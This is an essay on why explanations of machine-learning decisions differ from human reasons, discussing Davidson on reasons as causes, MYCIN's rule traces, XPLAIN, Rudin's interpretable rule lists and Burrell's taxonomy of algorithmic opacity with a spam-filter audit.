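# Why Explanations of Machine-Learning Decisions Differ from Human Reasons, and What "Opacity" Does and Does Not Capture

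## Reasons, causes and weights: what explaining a decision can mean

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to tell people why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, and other institutions use them to filter email, read scans and rank job candidates. People affected by a decision tend to ask for the reason behind it, but the system holds numbers fitted to records of past cases, and researchers have found it hard to turn those numbers into anything like a reason. Part of the difficulty is that "explanation" can mean different things. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observed that lawyers, regulators, philosophers and engineers all agree that explanations matter, but that few of them check what the others mean by the word.

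### From past cases to weights

A classifier is a program that puts each case into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or approve and refuse. It works from input features, which are the measured properties that people choose to give it: a word count, say, or an income. The simplest classifiers multiply each feature by a number, called its weight, and add up the results. Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

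score = 0.05 × income (in thousands) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address − 2

The lender approves applicants who score 0 or above. Each extra thousand of income raises the score by 0.05, each missed payment lowers it by 0.8, and the −2 is a constant. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand, two missed payments and three years at her address scores 2.0 − 1.6 + 0.3 − 2 = −1.3, so the lender refuses the loan.

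Training sets these weights, so nobody has to pick them by hand. A computer starts with arbitrary weights, scores many past applicants whose outcomes the lender already knows, and measures how far its scores are from those outcomes. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until further shifts bring little improvement.

A neural network stacks many calculations of this kind in layers. The first layer computes a set of weighted sums of the input features and puts each sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results become the input to the second layer, which has its own weights, and so on until the output. Layers let the effect of one feature depend on another. For instance, the lender might replace the count of missed payments with the count minus half the years at the address, or with zero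 if that is negative. Someone with two missed payments and ten years at one address could then miss a third without changing their score, while every missed payment would count in full for someone who has just moved in. The lender could no longer tell from a single weight how much a missed payment matters.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an invented applicant, Lucie, who asks for a mortgage. A network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, which is too low for the loan. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 units each, with about 150,000 weighted connections. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores that human credit assessors had given, so it presumably reproduces some of the assessors' mistakes as well.

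The bank in the story hides nothing from Lucie. It shows her the diagram, the training history and her own input, a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, and lets her watch the calculation run. She points to the number 13,483 in the middle of the network and asks what it means for her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself. When she asks whether the problem was her low income, her late card payments years ago, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter, the bank can only show her the arithmetic again.

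### What "why?" can ask for

Lucie has been given the full calculation, which is about as complete an account of the decision's causes as anyone could want. The cause of a decision is whatever in the system and its input produced the output. But a person who asks "why?" may want a reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, or that the decider thought did. Or they may want a justification, an account of why the decision, or the rule behind it, is correct.

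What favours an action, the reason someone acts on and what explains the action can all differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. A reduction in child obesity counts in the tax's favour, but she is corrupt and acts because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her reason is bad, but the tax may still be good policy. The entry also discusses Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so his supposed reason does not exist, and his false belief explains the killing. Machine decisions can involve similar differences. Our lender may correctly refuse someone who would have defaulted, while using a formula that penalises people for having moved house recently.

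The word "weight" adds to the confusion, because philosophers use it too. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, a person deciding whether to tell it judges which consideration weighs more. The lender's formula only loosely resembles this weighing. Some philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deny that reasons simply add up, and hold that the same consideration can be strong in one setting and weak in another. A network with several layers can reproduce that dependence on context. The deeper difference is that people can argue about how much weight a missed payment *should* have, whereas −0.8 is the number that gave the smallest error on a particular set of old loans.

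### When a reason is also a cause

Reasons and causes don't divide neatly between people and machines, because a person's reasons may also be causes of what they do. Around 1960 many philosophers thought they were not. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, describes their view that a man who knelt "because he had decided to propose" was not kneeling as an effect of his decision. The chapter gives Donald Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. Davidson (2001) reprinted his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in *Essays on Actions and Events* with only minor corrections.

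According to Davidson, a person has a reason for an action if they have some favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (a want, a principle, a passing urge) and believe that this action is of that kind. He called the attitude and belief together the primary reason. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise will do it, and exercises. He may still be exercising for a quite different reason, perhaps to please a friend, in which case he has a reason that he isn't acting on. Davidson argued that a person acts *because* of a reason only if the attitude and the belief cause the action. Opponents had proposed that a reason explains an action by fitting it into an intelligible pattern. But the man's wish to lose weight fits such a pattern just as well as his wish to please his friend, so the pattern can't be used to determine which one he acted on.

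Davidson's opponents also objected that causes need laws, and that no law fixes what a threatened or jealous person will do. He replied that someone can see that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Any law that covers the two events may describe them in different terms from ours. Suppose one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5 and another reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. The hurricane caused the catastrophe, but nobody would look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events. Similarly, the laws that connect a reason with an action may be stated only in terms of neurons or chemistry.

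This reply has a consequence for machines that Davidson did not draw. If the same event can be described in terms of reasons and in terms of physics, then pointing out that a model contains only numbers does not prove that it lacks reasons. To prove that, one would have to show that something more specific is missing.

Davidson's account suggests what to look for in a model. The model would need states that amount to favouring outputs of some kind and to taking the present case to call for one. Those states would have to make the output reasonable, at least judged by the states themselves, and they would have to cause it, not merely accompany it. They would also have to cause it in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and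 belief have caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, yet he did not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is, so there is no complete test for people that we could apply to machines.

The lender's formula fails well before that point. It contains a 2 for the missed payments and a weight of −0.8, but nothing that amounts to wanting to avoid losses or believing that this applicant is a bad risk. The lender's staff do have such attitudes, which explain why the lender uses a scoring formula but not why the weight is −0.8, since nobody chose that figure.

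The verdict is less obvious for a large network, because some pattern inside it might stand for "bad risk". Cappelen and Dever show how hard it can be to establish what a network is responding to. A system that very reliably recognises stop signs in photographs can fail when someone sticks a few pieces of coloured tape on the sign, which would hardly trouble a human driver. The network may have been responding to some other, very complicated property that happened to occur with stop signs in the training pictures. We would have to rule that out before crediting the network with the belief that a stop sign is ahead.

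Davidson's view of what reasons are has lost support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minority of philosophers still hold that the reasons people act on are states of mind. Othello broods on what Desdemona has done and hardly at all on his own beliefs, so it seems better to say that his reason is the supposed fact about her. The paper *Reasons for Action* (2011) likewise argues that Davidson's answer made it difficult to find a place for the agent's own reasons. On this newer view, two missed payments are at least the right sort of thing to be a reason, since they are a fact and that fact is in the input. But most accounts still require the agent to believe the fact, and on an influential view the agent must also see it as counting in favor of the action. Critics of that second requirement point to animals and small children, who seem to act for reasons without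 having the concept of one. Dropping the requirement may lower the bar for machines somewhat, but hardly enough for a model that only adds three products and a constant.

Cappelen and Dever point out that people explained and justified their actions for millennia while knowing nothing about the wiring of their brains. Giving reasons therefore does not require knowledge of internal structure. They find it very tempting to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant, but this seems too quick. In an example from Davidson, a man poisons Charles and believes he does it to spare Charles pain, but he also wants Charles out of the way. The man can be wrong about which motive he acted on. If the answer depends on which motive caused the act, then evidence about inner workings could bear on it, in a person or in a network, even if people usually manage without such evidence.

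### What the refused applicant still does not know

The applicant with the score of −1.3 is better placed than Lucie because she can check every number in her calculation, which fits on one line. Several questions still remain open.

She does not know why the weights have these values. The lender can give her a true causal answer, which is that these numbers gave the least error on this set of past loans, and a different set would have given different numbers. She also does not know whether the grounds are good ones. Spending more years at an address was associated with repayment in the past, but neither that fact nor further inspection of the 0.1 weight settles whether a lender ought to hold a recent move against somebody.

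She also cannot tell which fact to call *the* reason. Income contributes the largest positive amount, 2.0, but an income of 66 would have raised her score to exactly 0 and secured the loan. So would sixteen years at her address. With no missed payments, she would have scored 0.3. The formula does not rank these changes.

People usually single one out by comparison. A contrastive question has the form "why this outcome rather than that one?", and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, calls the outcome that did not happen the "foil". The applicant may ask why the lender refused her but approved a neighbour with the same income and the same three years at his address. If he has no missed payments, the answer is her missed payments. She may instead ask about a colleague who also missed two payments and has been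 three years at her address, but who got the loan with an income of 70 and a score of 0.2. Then the answer is income. Both answers are correct, and they come from the same formula and the same refusal. They differ because the applicant chose a different comparison each time. Attribution scores, which give each feature's contribution to an output relative to some baseline, depend on a similar choice.

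*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold 2018) distinguishes explanations from causes and reasons. Causes and reasons can exist whether or not anyone understands them, but an explanation depends on context and on what someone comes to understand. Mittelstadt and colleagues list questions that the subject of a decision is likely to have, including whether the system is treating her fairly and what she could do differently next time. The formula is a very good guide to what our applicant could do differently, provided the lender does not retrain it before she applies again. It also shows her which features count and by how much, but to judge whether the system is treating her fairly she would still need an argument about whether they should.

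Two questions follow. The first is why the explanations people can get from machine-learning systems fall short of reasons, and whether the shortfall shrinks as researchers learn more about what happens inside the systems. The second is whether "opacity" is the right name for what the refused applicant is missing. People dissatisfied with a machine decision usually complain that the system is opaque, which broadly means that someone doesn't know how it gets from input to output, but the applicant knows this exactly.

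## Rule-based expert systems: what programs that could answer "why" explained

Nobody chose the numbers in the refused applicant's formula. Rule-based expert systems, an older kind of program, consist of if-then statements that people wrote one at a time in the vocabulary of their own profession. Some of these programs could respond when a user typed WHY. If machine decisions lacked reasons only because they came from fitted weights, the decisions of these programs should have had reasons.

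MYCIN is an expert system with an unusually full published record. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to help physicians work out which organisms were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's own history, the aim of making the program explain itself developed gradually. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, first added a command that displayed the current rule as computer code, which helped with debugging. The group then realised that physicians might find the same rule useful in English. Randall Davis renamed the command WHY and extended it so that a user could repeat it to move up through the program's reasoning.

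### Rules, certainty factors and goals

A MYCIN rule has a premise, which is a list of conditions, and a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that if an organism is round and has a negative result on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory dye test, then it is *Neisseria*, with a strength of 0.8. Experts supplied the medical content, and the team encoded it using a library of 60 building blocks. Each block had an English template, so the program could print any rule as a readable sentence.

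The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true) that sets how much belief the conclusion should get if the premise is certain. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Factors of 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the second rule adds half of the remaining distance to 1. In one consultation, the physician's answer gave *E. coli* a factor of 0.3, and three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

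These numbers were not easy to interpret, even though people chose them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a revised version of his 1983 article on MYCIN's rules, Clancey found that the factors in rules about causes generally mixed probability with costs and benefits. A high factor could mean that an organism was likely or that a physician must not overlook it when choosing a treatment, and the printed rule did not separate the two.

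MYCIN reasons by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts it needs. If the goal is to identify the organism causing a patient's meningitis, the program collects every rule that draws a conclusion about the organism's identity and checks the premises. Any condition not yet established becomes a new goal, with its own rules to try. When the program has no rule for a fact, it prompts the physician for it. As it runs, it builds a history tree that records each goal, the questions and rules used to pursue it, and the condition on which any rule failed.

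### Three WHYs about one patient

Clancey reproduces a MYCIN consultation about a patient called J. Smith. Question 23 is whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are weakened. The physician types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN restates this as a question about why the fact is important, and prints Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, then he is definitely not immunosuppressed.

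The physician types WHY again, this time to ask why immunosuppression matters. The program moves up one goal and prints Rule 395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, then he has definitely not received corticosteroids, drugs that suppress the immune system.

In response to a third WHY, MYCIN displays Rule 543, which is about the organisms causing the infection. MYCIN lists three conditions it has already established: the infection is meningitis, it is bacterial, and only circumstantial evidence is available. The remaining condition is that Smith is receiving corticosteroids. If it holds, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The last figure is missing from the chapter's text, but *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982), an earlier version of the work, gives it as 0.1.

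The physician then answers no to question 23. Smith is not immunosuppressed by Rule 343 and has not had steroids by Rule 395, so Rule 543 fails on its fourth condition. After the consultation, the physician can ask whether the program considered steroids, and the program will display the failed condition and cite Rule 395 as the source.

These answers were faithful because they showed the rules the program had used. But the designers had given WHY a narrow meaning. The program translated it into a question about which rule contained the current goal and what that rule drew a conclusion about. The answer was therefore a trace, a record of the program's steps. It gave no reason for the rule itself, so the physician could see that steroids bear on *E. coli* but not why.

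The medical answer is that steroids impair the immune response and leave the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. MYCIN contained none of this information. Clancey points out that its rules did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The trace was quite good for answering some contrastive questions. Scott and colleagues describe a user who asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program looked up the rules that could have led it to identify the organism as streptococcus, found only Rule 33, and reported that the rule required a round organism, whereas this one was a rod. A rule with strict conditions can supply the single failed condition that was missing in the refused applicant's case, at least when only one rule leads to the outcome in question.

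### What the rules left out

The gaps became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He had assumed that rules supplied by experts and printable in English by a computer would make good teaching material.

One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975, soon after joining the project, about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what every word meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule exists because tetracycline binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. A physician needs to know this to judge when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child, for example, stained teeth may be acceptable.

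When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey concluded that experts mostly do not go through the justification when they treat an ordinary case, and that some may never have learned it. Psychologists have tested more generally how well people know their own reasons, but even this informal finding undermines a simple contrast between physicians who have reasons and programs that have rules. The physicians did, however, belong to a profession in which somebody could look the matter up or dispute it.

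Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | What makes the rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A Gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) | The typical properties of the class |
| Cause | Steroids point to *E. coli* and similar bacteria | A process that links the two |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge |
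| Domain fact | An oral drug that the gut absorbs poorly has not been given adequately | What "adequately" means in medicine |

For three of these kinds of rule, a teacher can usually just state the property, the common knowledge or the definition. Causal rules are harder to explain because there is no natural place to stop. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding, but most people are satisfied well before that, when they hear that the drug stains teeth, because they already know why stained teeth are bad. Clancey inferred that a satisfying explanation connects the rule to something the listener already accepts.

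He tried this on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. A small program restated the data in each rule as steps in a standard account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one type of bacterium, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. This is much closer to a reason than the original rule, although the reader still has to know how the organism gets from the lungs to the brain's lining.

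An explanation can also be helpful without being true. To remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests a bacterial infection, medical students learned to think of bacteria eating the glucose. Research has since discredited that account, but it remained a useful mnemonic. A student could apply the rule correctly, and feel that she understood it, while being wrong about why it works.

### Why one question came before another

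The order of steps in a MYCIN trace often meant nothing, though users may reasonably assume that it did. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number depended only on when someone had entered it. If a student asked why MYCIN took up alcoholism before steroids, the only correct answer was that the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. A physician might choose the same order because alcoholism seemed the more likely explanation.

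In other places, the order of a rule's conditions had a purpose that the rule did not state. Rule 535 requires the patient to be older than 17 before it mentions alcoholism. The rule's writers put the age condition there to keep the program from asking about a child's drinking. But both conditions appear in the same numbered list, so a reader could easily take age for medical evidence. A readable rule can therefore give the wrong impression of what counts in favour of its conclusion.

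Clancey grouped the missing material under three headings. Strategy is the plan for deciding which goals and hypotheses to pursue first. Structure is the set of classifications that the plan relies on, such as the division of a disease's causes into common and unusual ones. Support is whatever justifies a rule, such as the effect of steroids on immunity. He reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated the strategy and structure separately. Its general instructions included pursuing the common causes of a disease, then any unusual ones. For bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN could look up which organisms counted as unusual causes and consider those.

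The conversion took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, because the purposes of individual conditions were not recorded anywhere else. It also made explanation harder in one respect. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* notes that simply translating NEOMYCIN's general instructions into English did not produce useful explanations, because someone had to connect the instructions to the patient. When Clancey compared several other expert systems, he found that none of them represented support knowledge and that they performed well enough without it.

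Looking back in 1993, Clancey thought that the framework had held up but that he had misunderstood what the rules were. In 1975 he had labelled his printout of them "What Mycin Knows", but he now wrote that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. He also no longer saw support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. People can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change, so he preferred to record what had been wrong with the rule's previous version and how people had been using it. He thought students should learn who had drawn up a classification of diseases and where experts disagreed about it.

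This seems right about classifications, which people design for a purpose. It is less convincing for the tetracycline rule. Tetracycline stains children's teeth regardless of anyone's purposes, and that fact would support the rule even if the person who entered the rule had never heard of the staining. How much the fact should count depends on the circumstances, such as whether the alternative is an untreated infection.

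### An attempt to record the justification

William Swartout, then at MIT, met the same problem in the Digitalis Advisor, an existing program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is hard to prescribe because a helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes how the program checked for high blood calcium and then set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. The program could print that step but not the reason for it, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely.

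The trace also included steps that the computer needed for record-keeping but that had little to do with medicine. When the program checked a patient's thyroid function, its explanation included several lines about adding a condition to one internal list and removing it from another. Swartout expected these lines to confuse physicians more than help them. He compared the program to someone who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

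In 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the digitalis program and say aloud any questions that occurred to them. He made no formal analysis, but reports in *XPLAIN* (1983) that the questions fell into three main types. Some were about method, such as how the program had calculated a target level of the drug, and a trace can answer those. Others sought justification. One person wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The third type was about what the program's own questions meant. For example, one user did not know whether kidney function that was abnormal but unchanging counted as "stable".

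Swartout built XPLAIN to answer the requests for justification. He reasoned that the programmer had the missing knowledge in mind while writing the program, so he had a computer write the program and keep a record as it worked. People supplied this automatic programmer with a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contained facts, such as that raised calcium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The domain principles were methods, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a finding that makes the drug's harmful effects worse.

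The automatic programmer broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals, such as anticipating poisoning. It matched the principles against the facts at each stage until it reached basic operations like multiplication. When a physician asked why the advisor was reducing a dose, XPLAIN could trace the record back from the multiplication to the principle and the fact about calcium. Its justification therefore also described how that step got into the program, which a separately written note could not guarantee.

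XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the Digitalis Advisor in this way. It did not deal with confusion about the meaning of terms, and it had no further justification for the facts and principles it took from people. Stopping there is reasonable if those people are right. The method also depends on principles from which someone can derive the program. Training a network also leaves a record of millions of small changes to weights, but none of it corresponds to the principle about giving less of a drug.

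### What physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked physicians what they would require of a computer consultant. Of the 146 who responded, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in 1980, and the other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated community physicians who received the questionnaire by post. Each physician rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 to +2, where a positive rating meant that the requirement was important.

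The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked highest, with an average score of 1.42. Portability and flexible access came next at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in planning treatment scored −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

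The ratings don't quite establish that, because most of the physicians had never used the systems they were asked about, and 46% reported no experience with computers at all. The respondents were also a narrow group, according to a footnote in the study, and their low scores for perfection may only mean that they considered it unrealistic. They might have been far less tolerant of a program that was wrong twice as often as a colleague.

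The questionnaire also did not distinguish a trace from a justification. Based on the result, Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", a standard that the story about bacteria eating glucose would meet.

### From written rules to learned ones

MYCIN's decisions were easier to explain than those of the lender's formula. Clancey could ask the people who wrote its rules what a condition was for. The rules used a small technical vocabulary, and the program could interpret many questions typed in English with a dictionary of about 1,400 words. Each rule was a separate step that a physician could read and dispute without seeing the rest.

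Reading the steps one at a time did not give users an overview. Wallis and Shortliffe observe in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that to understand MYCIN's overall reasoning, a user had to ask to see every rule it had used. The rules in Clancey's examples are numbered as high as 578. WHY could combine several rules into one answer, but only if the user added a number for the level of detail, and users seldom did.

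Modern researchers have tried to avoid this problem by having a computer learn a set of rules so short that anyone can read all of it. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, gives an example that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
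2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list in records from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

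where λ is a penalty that the user sets. With λ at 0.01, a longer list is preferable only if each additional rule reduces the errors by more than one percentage point. Rudin reports that the result is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

She argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use interpretable models like this one, which are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The alternative is to use a complicated model and have a separate method generate a post hoc explanation, one produced after the decision. If that explanation always matched the model, she points out, nobody would need the model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which.

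Rudin uses the Rashomon set to argue that a simple model need not be less accurate. The set is named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Let L(*f*) be the error of a model *f*, and let *f\** be the best model of the type under consideration. The Rashomon set contains every model with L(*f*) ≤ L(*f\**) + ε, where ε is a small loss of accuracy that the user would accept. For many datasets, a large number of models are almost equally good, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one.

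This argument is about what is likely, so it gives people a good reason to look for a simple model before choosing a complicated one, but for a particular dataset the set may contain nothing a person could read. Rudin makes the claim mainly for data whose features already mean something, such as ages and counts of offences. Photographs and text are harder, because a person would learn no more from a rule about the brightness of one pixel than Lucie, the mortgage applicant with the network's full calculation in front of her, learned from the number 13,483.

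Rudin and others have tried to extend the approach to images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen et al., 2019) describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing patches of the photograph with patches from its training pictures, so that a user can see which beak or wing it matched. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) reports that changes people barely notice, such as JPEG compression, could alter the network's similarity scores. A user can see that the network matched two patches without knowing which shared features led to the match. Nobody has a rule list that is short enough to read and can handle open-ended language tasks, such as translation or answering questions.

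### Whether a learned rule has a justification

Suppose a court uses the four-line list, and a 19-year-old man asks why the list classed him as likely to be arrested. The court can show him the first rule. If he asks why that rule is there, the court can't consult its author as Clancey did. It can tell him that including the rule lowered the penalised error on past cases. That is a true causal answer, and it resembles what the lender could say about its weight of −0.8.

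The rule still has some justification. Men of that age in the records were arrested again often enough to make the prediction reasonable, provided that new defendants resemble the old ones. Clancey's scheme includes such rules among causal rules as empirical associations, which are correlations whose underlying process nobody understands. He presumably would have kept one in MYCIN if it worked.

An association still leaves out the underlying process, which the tetracycline case supplied. Young men might be arrested more because they commit more offences, or because police watch them more closely. Either would produce the same records and the same rule, but a judge who believed the second explanation might well refuse to use the rule to detain anyone. Knowing the process also helps a judge recognise exceptions. If the 19-year-old has just lost the use of his legs, a judge would probably think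 him less likely to commit a burglary, but she would be relying on her own ideas about why young men offend, since the list contains none.

After the algorithm has found the correlation, people can look for the missing process, as medical researchers often do. If they find one, the learned rule is as well justified as many rules that physicians wrote. That search is much easier to begin with a readable rule than with 150,000 connections.

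The Rashomon set supports Rudin's case for simple models, but it also makes the defendant's question harder to answer. If many lists fit the records with nearly equal accuracy, one of them may rely less on age and classify this man as unlikely to be arrested. The court would then need a reason for having used the list that counted against him, and its only reason may be that this list made slightly fewer errors on past cases.

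Even within the chosen list, the order of the rules affects which reason a person gets. For example, the first rule applies to a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, so a trace would cite his age and sex. His record alone would have led to the same prediction under the third rule, but the program never reaches that rule.

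## Burrell's audit of two small classifiers

The defendant can read the whole rule list that classified him, but most people can't do this with the systems that classify them. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell tries to identify what prevents them. She calls systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines opaque because people who receive a classification rarely have any concrete sense of how or why it followed from the inputs, and may not know all the inputs.

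### Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity because she thinks they need different remedies.

Legal scholars had written mostly about deliberate secrecy. A company may hide how its system works to stay ahead of competitors or to stop people from gaming it, since spammers who knew what a filter looked for could write around it. Burrell also takes seriously the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's less charitable explanation, that secrecy can conceal discrimination or the manipulation of customers. Pasquale used "opacity" to mean "remediable incomprehensibility", and secrecy fits that phrase because a regulator can order a company to disclose its code. If publication would ruin the system, the company can show the code to an independent auditor who keeps it confidential.

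Disclosure is of little use to people who can't read code, a form of opacity that Burrell calls technical illiteracy. The remedy is to educate the public and people such as journalists who investigate these systems on its behalf. This would take years, and it would only help if the code contained something that a trained reader could understand.

Technical training does not remove Burrell's remaining form of opacity. She describes it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions, which is typical of machine learning, and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". The number of dimensions is roughly the number of input features. The training program may be short and clearly written, and the data may make sense to someone reading it. But the weights come from running the program on the data, and a skilled programmer with access to everything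 may still not understand the result.

Burrell has no single remedy for this mismatch. Designers could avoid machine learning in some critical applications, or limit a model to its most important features. They could also test a system's outputs for discrimination without explaining any of them. For example, a bank could compare how often it refuses men and women with similar finances. This might reveal a serious problem without explaining the decision about Lucie's mortgage.

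### Twenty-five boxes of weights

Burrell illustrated the mismatch with what she calls a lightweight code audit, running and altering code from exercises in which students build small classifiers. Teaching code was a good choice because it removed the other two obstacles. The code and data were not secret, and Burrell could read them, so anything still puzzling had to have another source.

One of the programs is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Burrell describes each image as a grid of 8 × 8 pixels, with a number for the brightness of each. These numbers feed a hidden layer of 25 units, which sits between the input and the output. Each hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel and passes on a value between 0 and 1. Ten output units, one for each digit, combine these values, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest output.

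Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so a programmer can lay the weights out in the shape of the image and shade each square according to its weight. Burrell displays the hidden layer as 25 such boxes. She found none that corresponds to a horizontal bar or a closed loop, features that a person dividing up the task might assign to separate units. If the units did detect such features, the network would have something close to a reason for answering 9, which is that the image contains a loop with a stroke below it. When Burrell retrained the network on the same data, she got different boxes, because training starts from random weights.

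It is unclear how much the look of the boxes proves. *Neural Networks Learning*, a blog post by gtraskas (2018), works through a digit exercise from Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course. Like Burrell's network, the one in the post has 25 hidden units, but its images are 20 × 20 pixels, and it has 10,285 weights in total. According to the post, the hidden units roughly correspond to detectors for "strokes and other patterns", whereas Burrell saw no pattern in hers. Both judgments rest on looking at pictures of weights. A better test would show the network a bar in various positions and record which units respond, though even that might miss a loop that the network represents with several units together.

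The second training run is better evidence. gtraskas puts the network's accuracy on its training images at about 95%, and expects it to vary by around one percentage point depending on the random starting weights. Two networks can therefore do the task about equally well with different hidden units. Someone who worked out what the hidden units in one network detect would have explained how that network recognises a 9, but might have to start again with the other.

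Burrell concedes that people don't recognise digits by conscious reasoning either; they just see a scribbled 4 as a 4. This weakens the example considerably, because people, like the network, do the task without consulting reasons. But people can usually point to a reason afterwards. If two people disagree about a postcode, one can point out that the loop at the top isn't closed, and the other can look and agree or object, but they would find nothing to discuss in a box of grey squares.

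### An email without "money" or "please"

Burrell's second program, a spam filter that uses 1,899 words, is a fairer test because people can often say why an email is spam. *Programming Exercise 6*, a handout from Ng's course, describes how such a filter works. The program first converts the email to lower case and removes its formatting. It replaces every number with the word "number" and every web address with "httpaddr". Then it reduces words to their stems, so "discount", "discounted" and "discounting" count as the same word. The question "Anyone knows how much it costs to host a web portal?" becomes "anyon know how much it cost to host a web portal".

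The program then scores the email with the same kind of formula as the lender's, but with 1,899 features. Each feature is 1 if a particular word occurs in the email and 0 if it doesn't, so every word present adds its weight to the score. The program labels an email as spam if it scores above 0. A method called a support vector machine sets the weights by finding the widest gap between the spam and the legitimate email, while tolerating a few mistakes. In the handout's version, the filter trains on 4,000 emails and then correctly classifies about 98.5% of another 1,000.

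The largest weights in Burrell's filter are for "our" (0.50) and "click" (0.46). "Nigeria" has a weight of −0.001861, so its presence makes an email look very slightly less like spam. The weight for "our" is about 270 times as large in magnitude.

Burrell looked at the word "Nigeria" because she was testing the filter on a well-known type of scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it. People often call these Nigerian scams, or 419 scams after the section of Nigeria's criminal code that deals with fraud. The filter correctly classified her example as spam, but stopped doing so after she removed the mentions of money and the word "please".

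She contrasts this with how a person would read the same email. People recognise the genre and notice that a stranger is confiding in them, that the story is implausible, and that it is leading up to a request. A mention of Nigeria would make many readers more suspicious. Concluding that the email is a scam also gives them a reason to block it, because anyone who believes the story may lose money.

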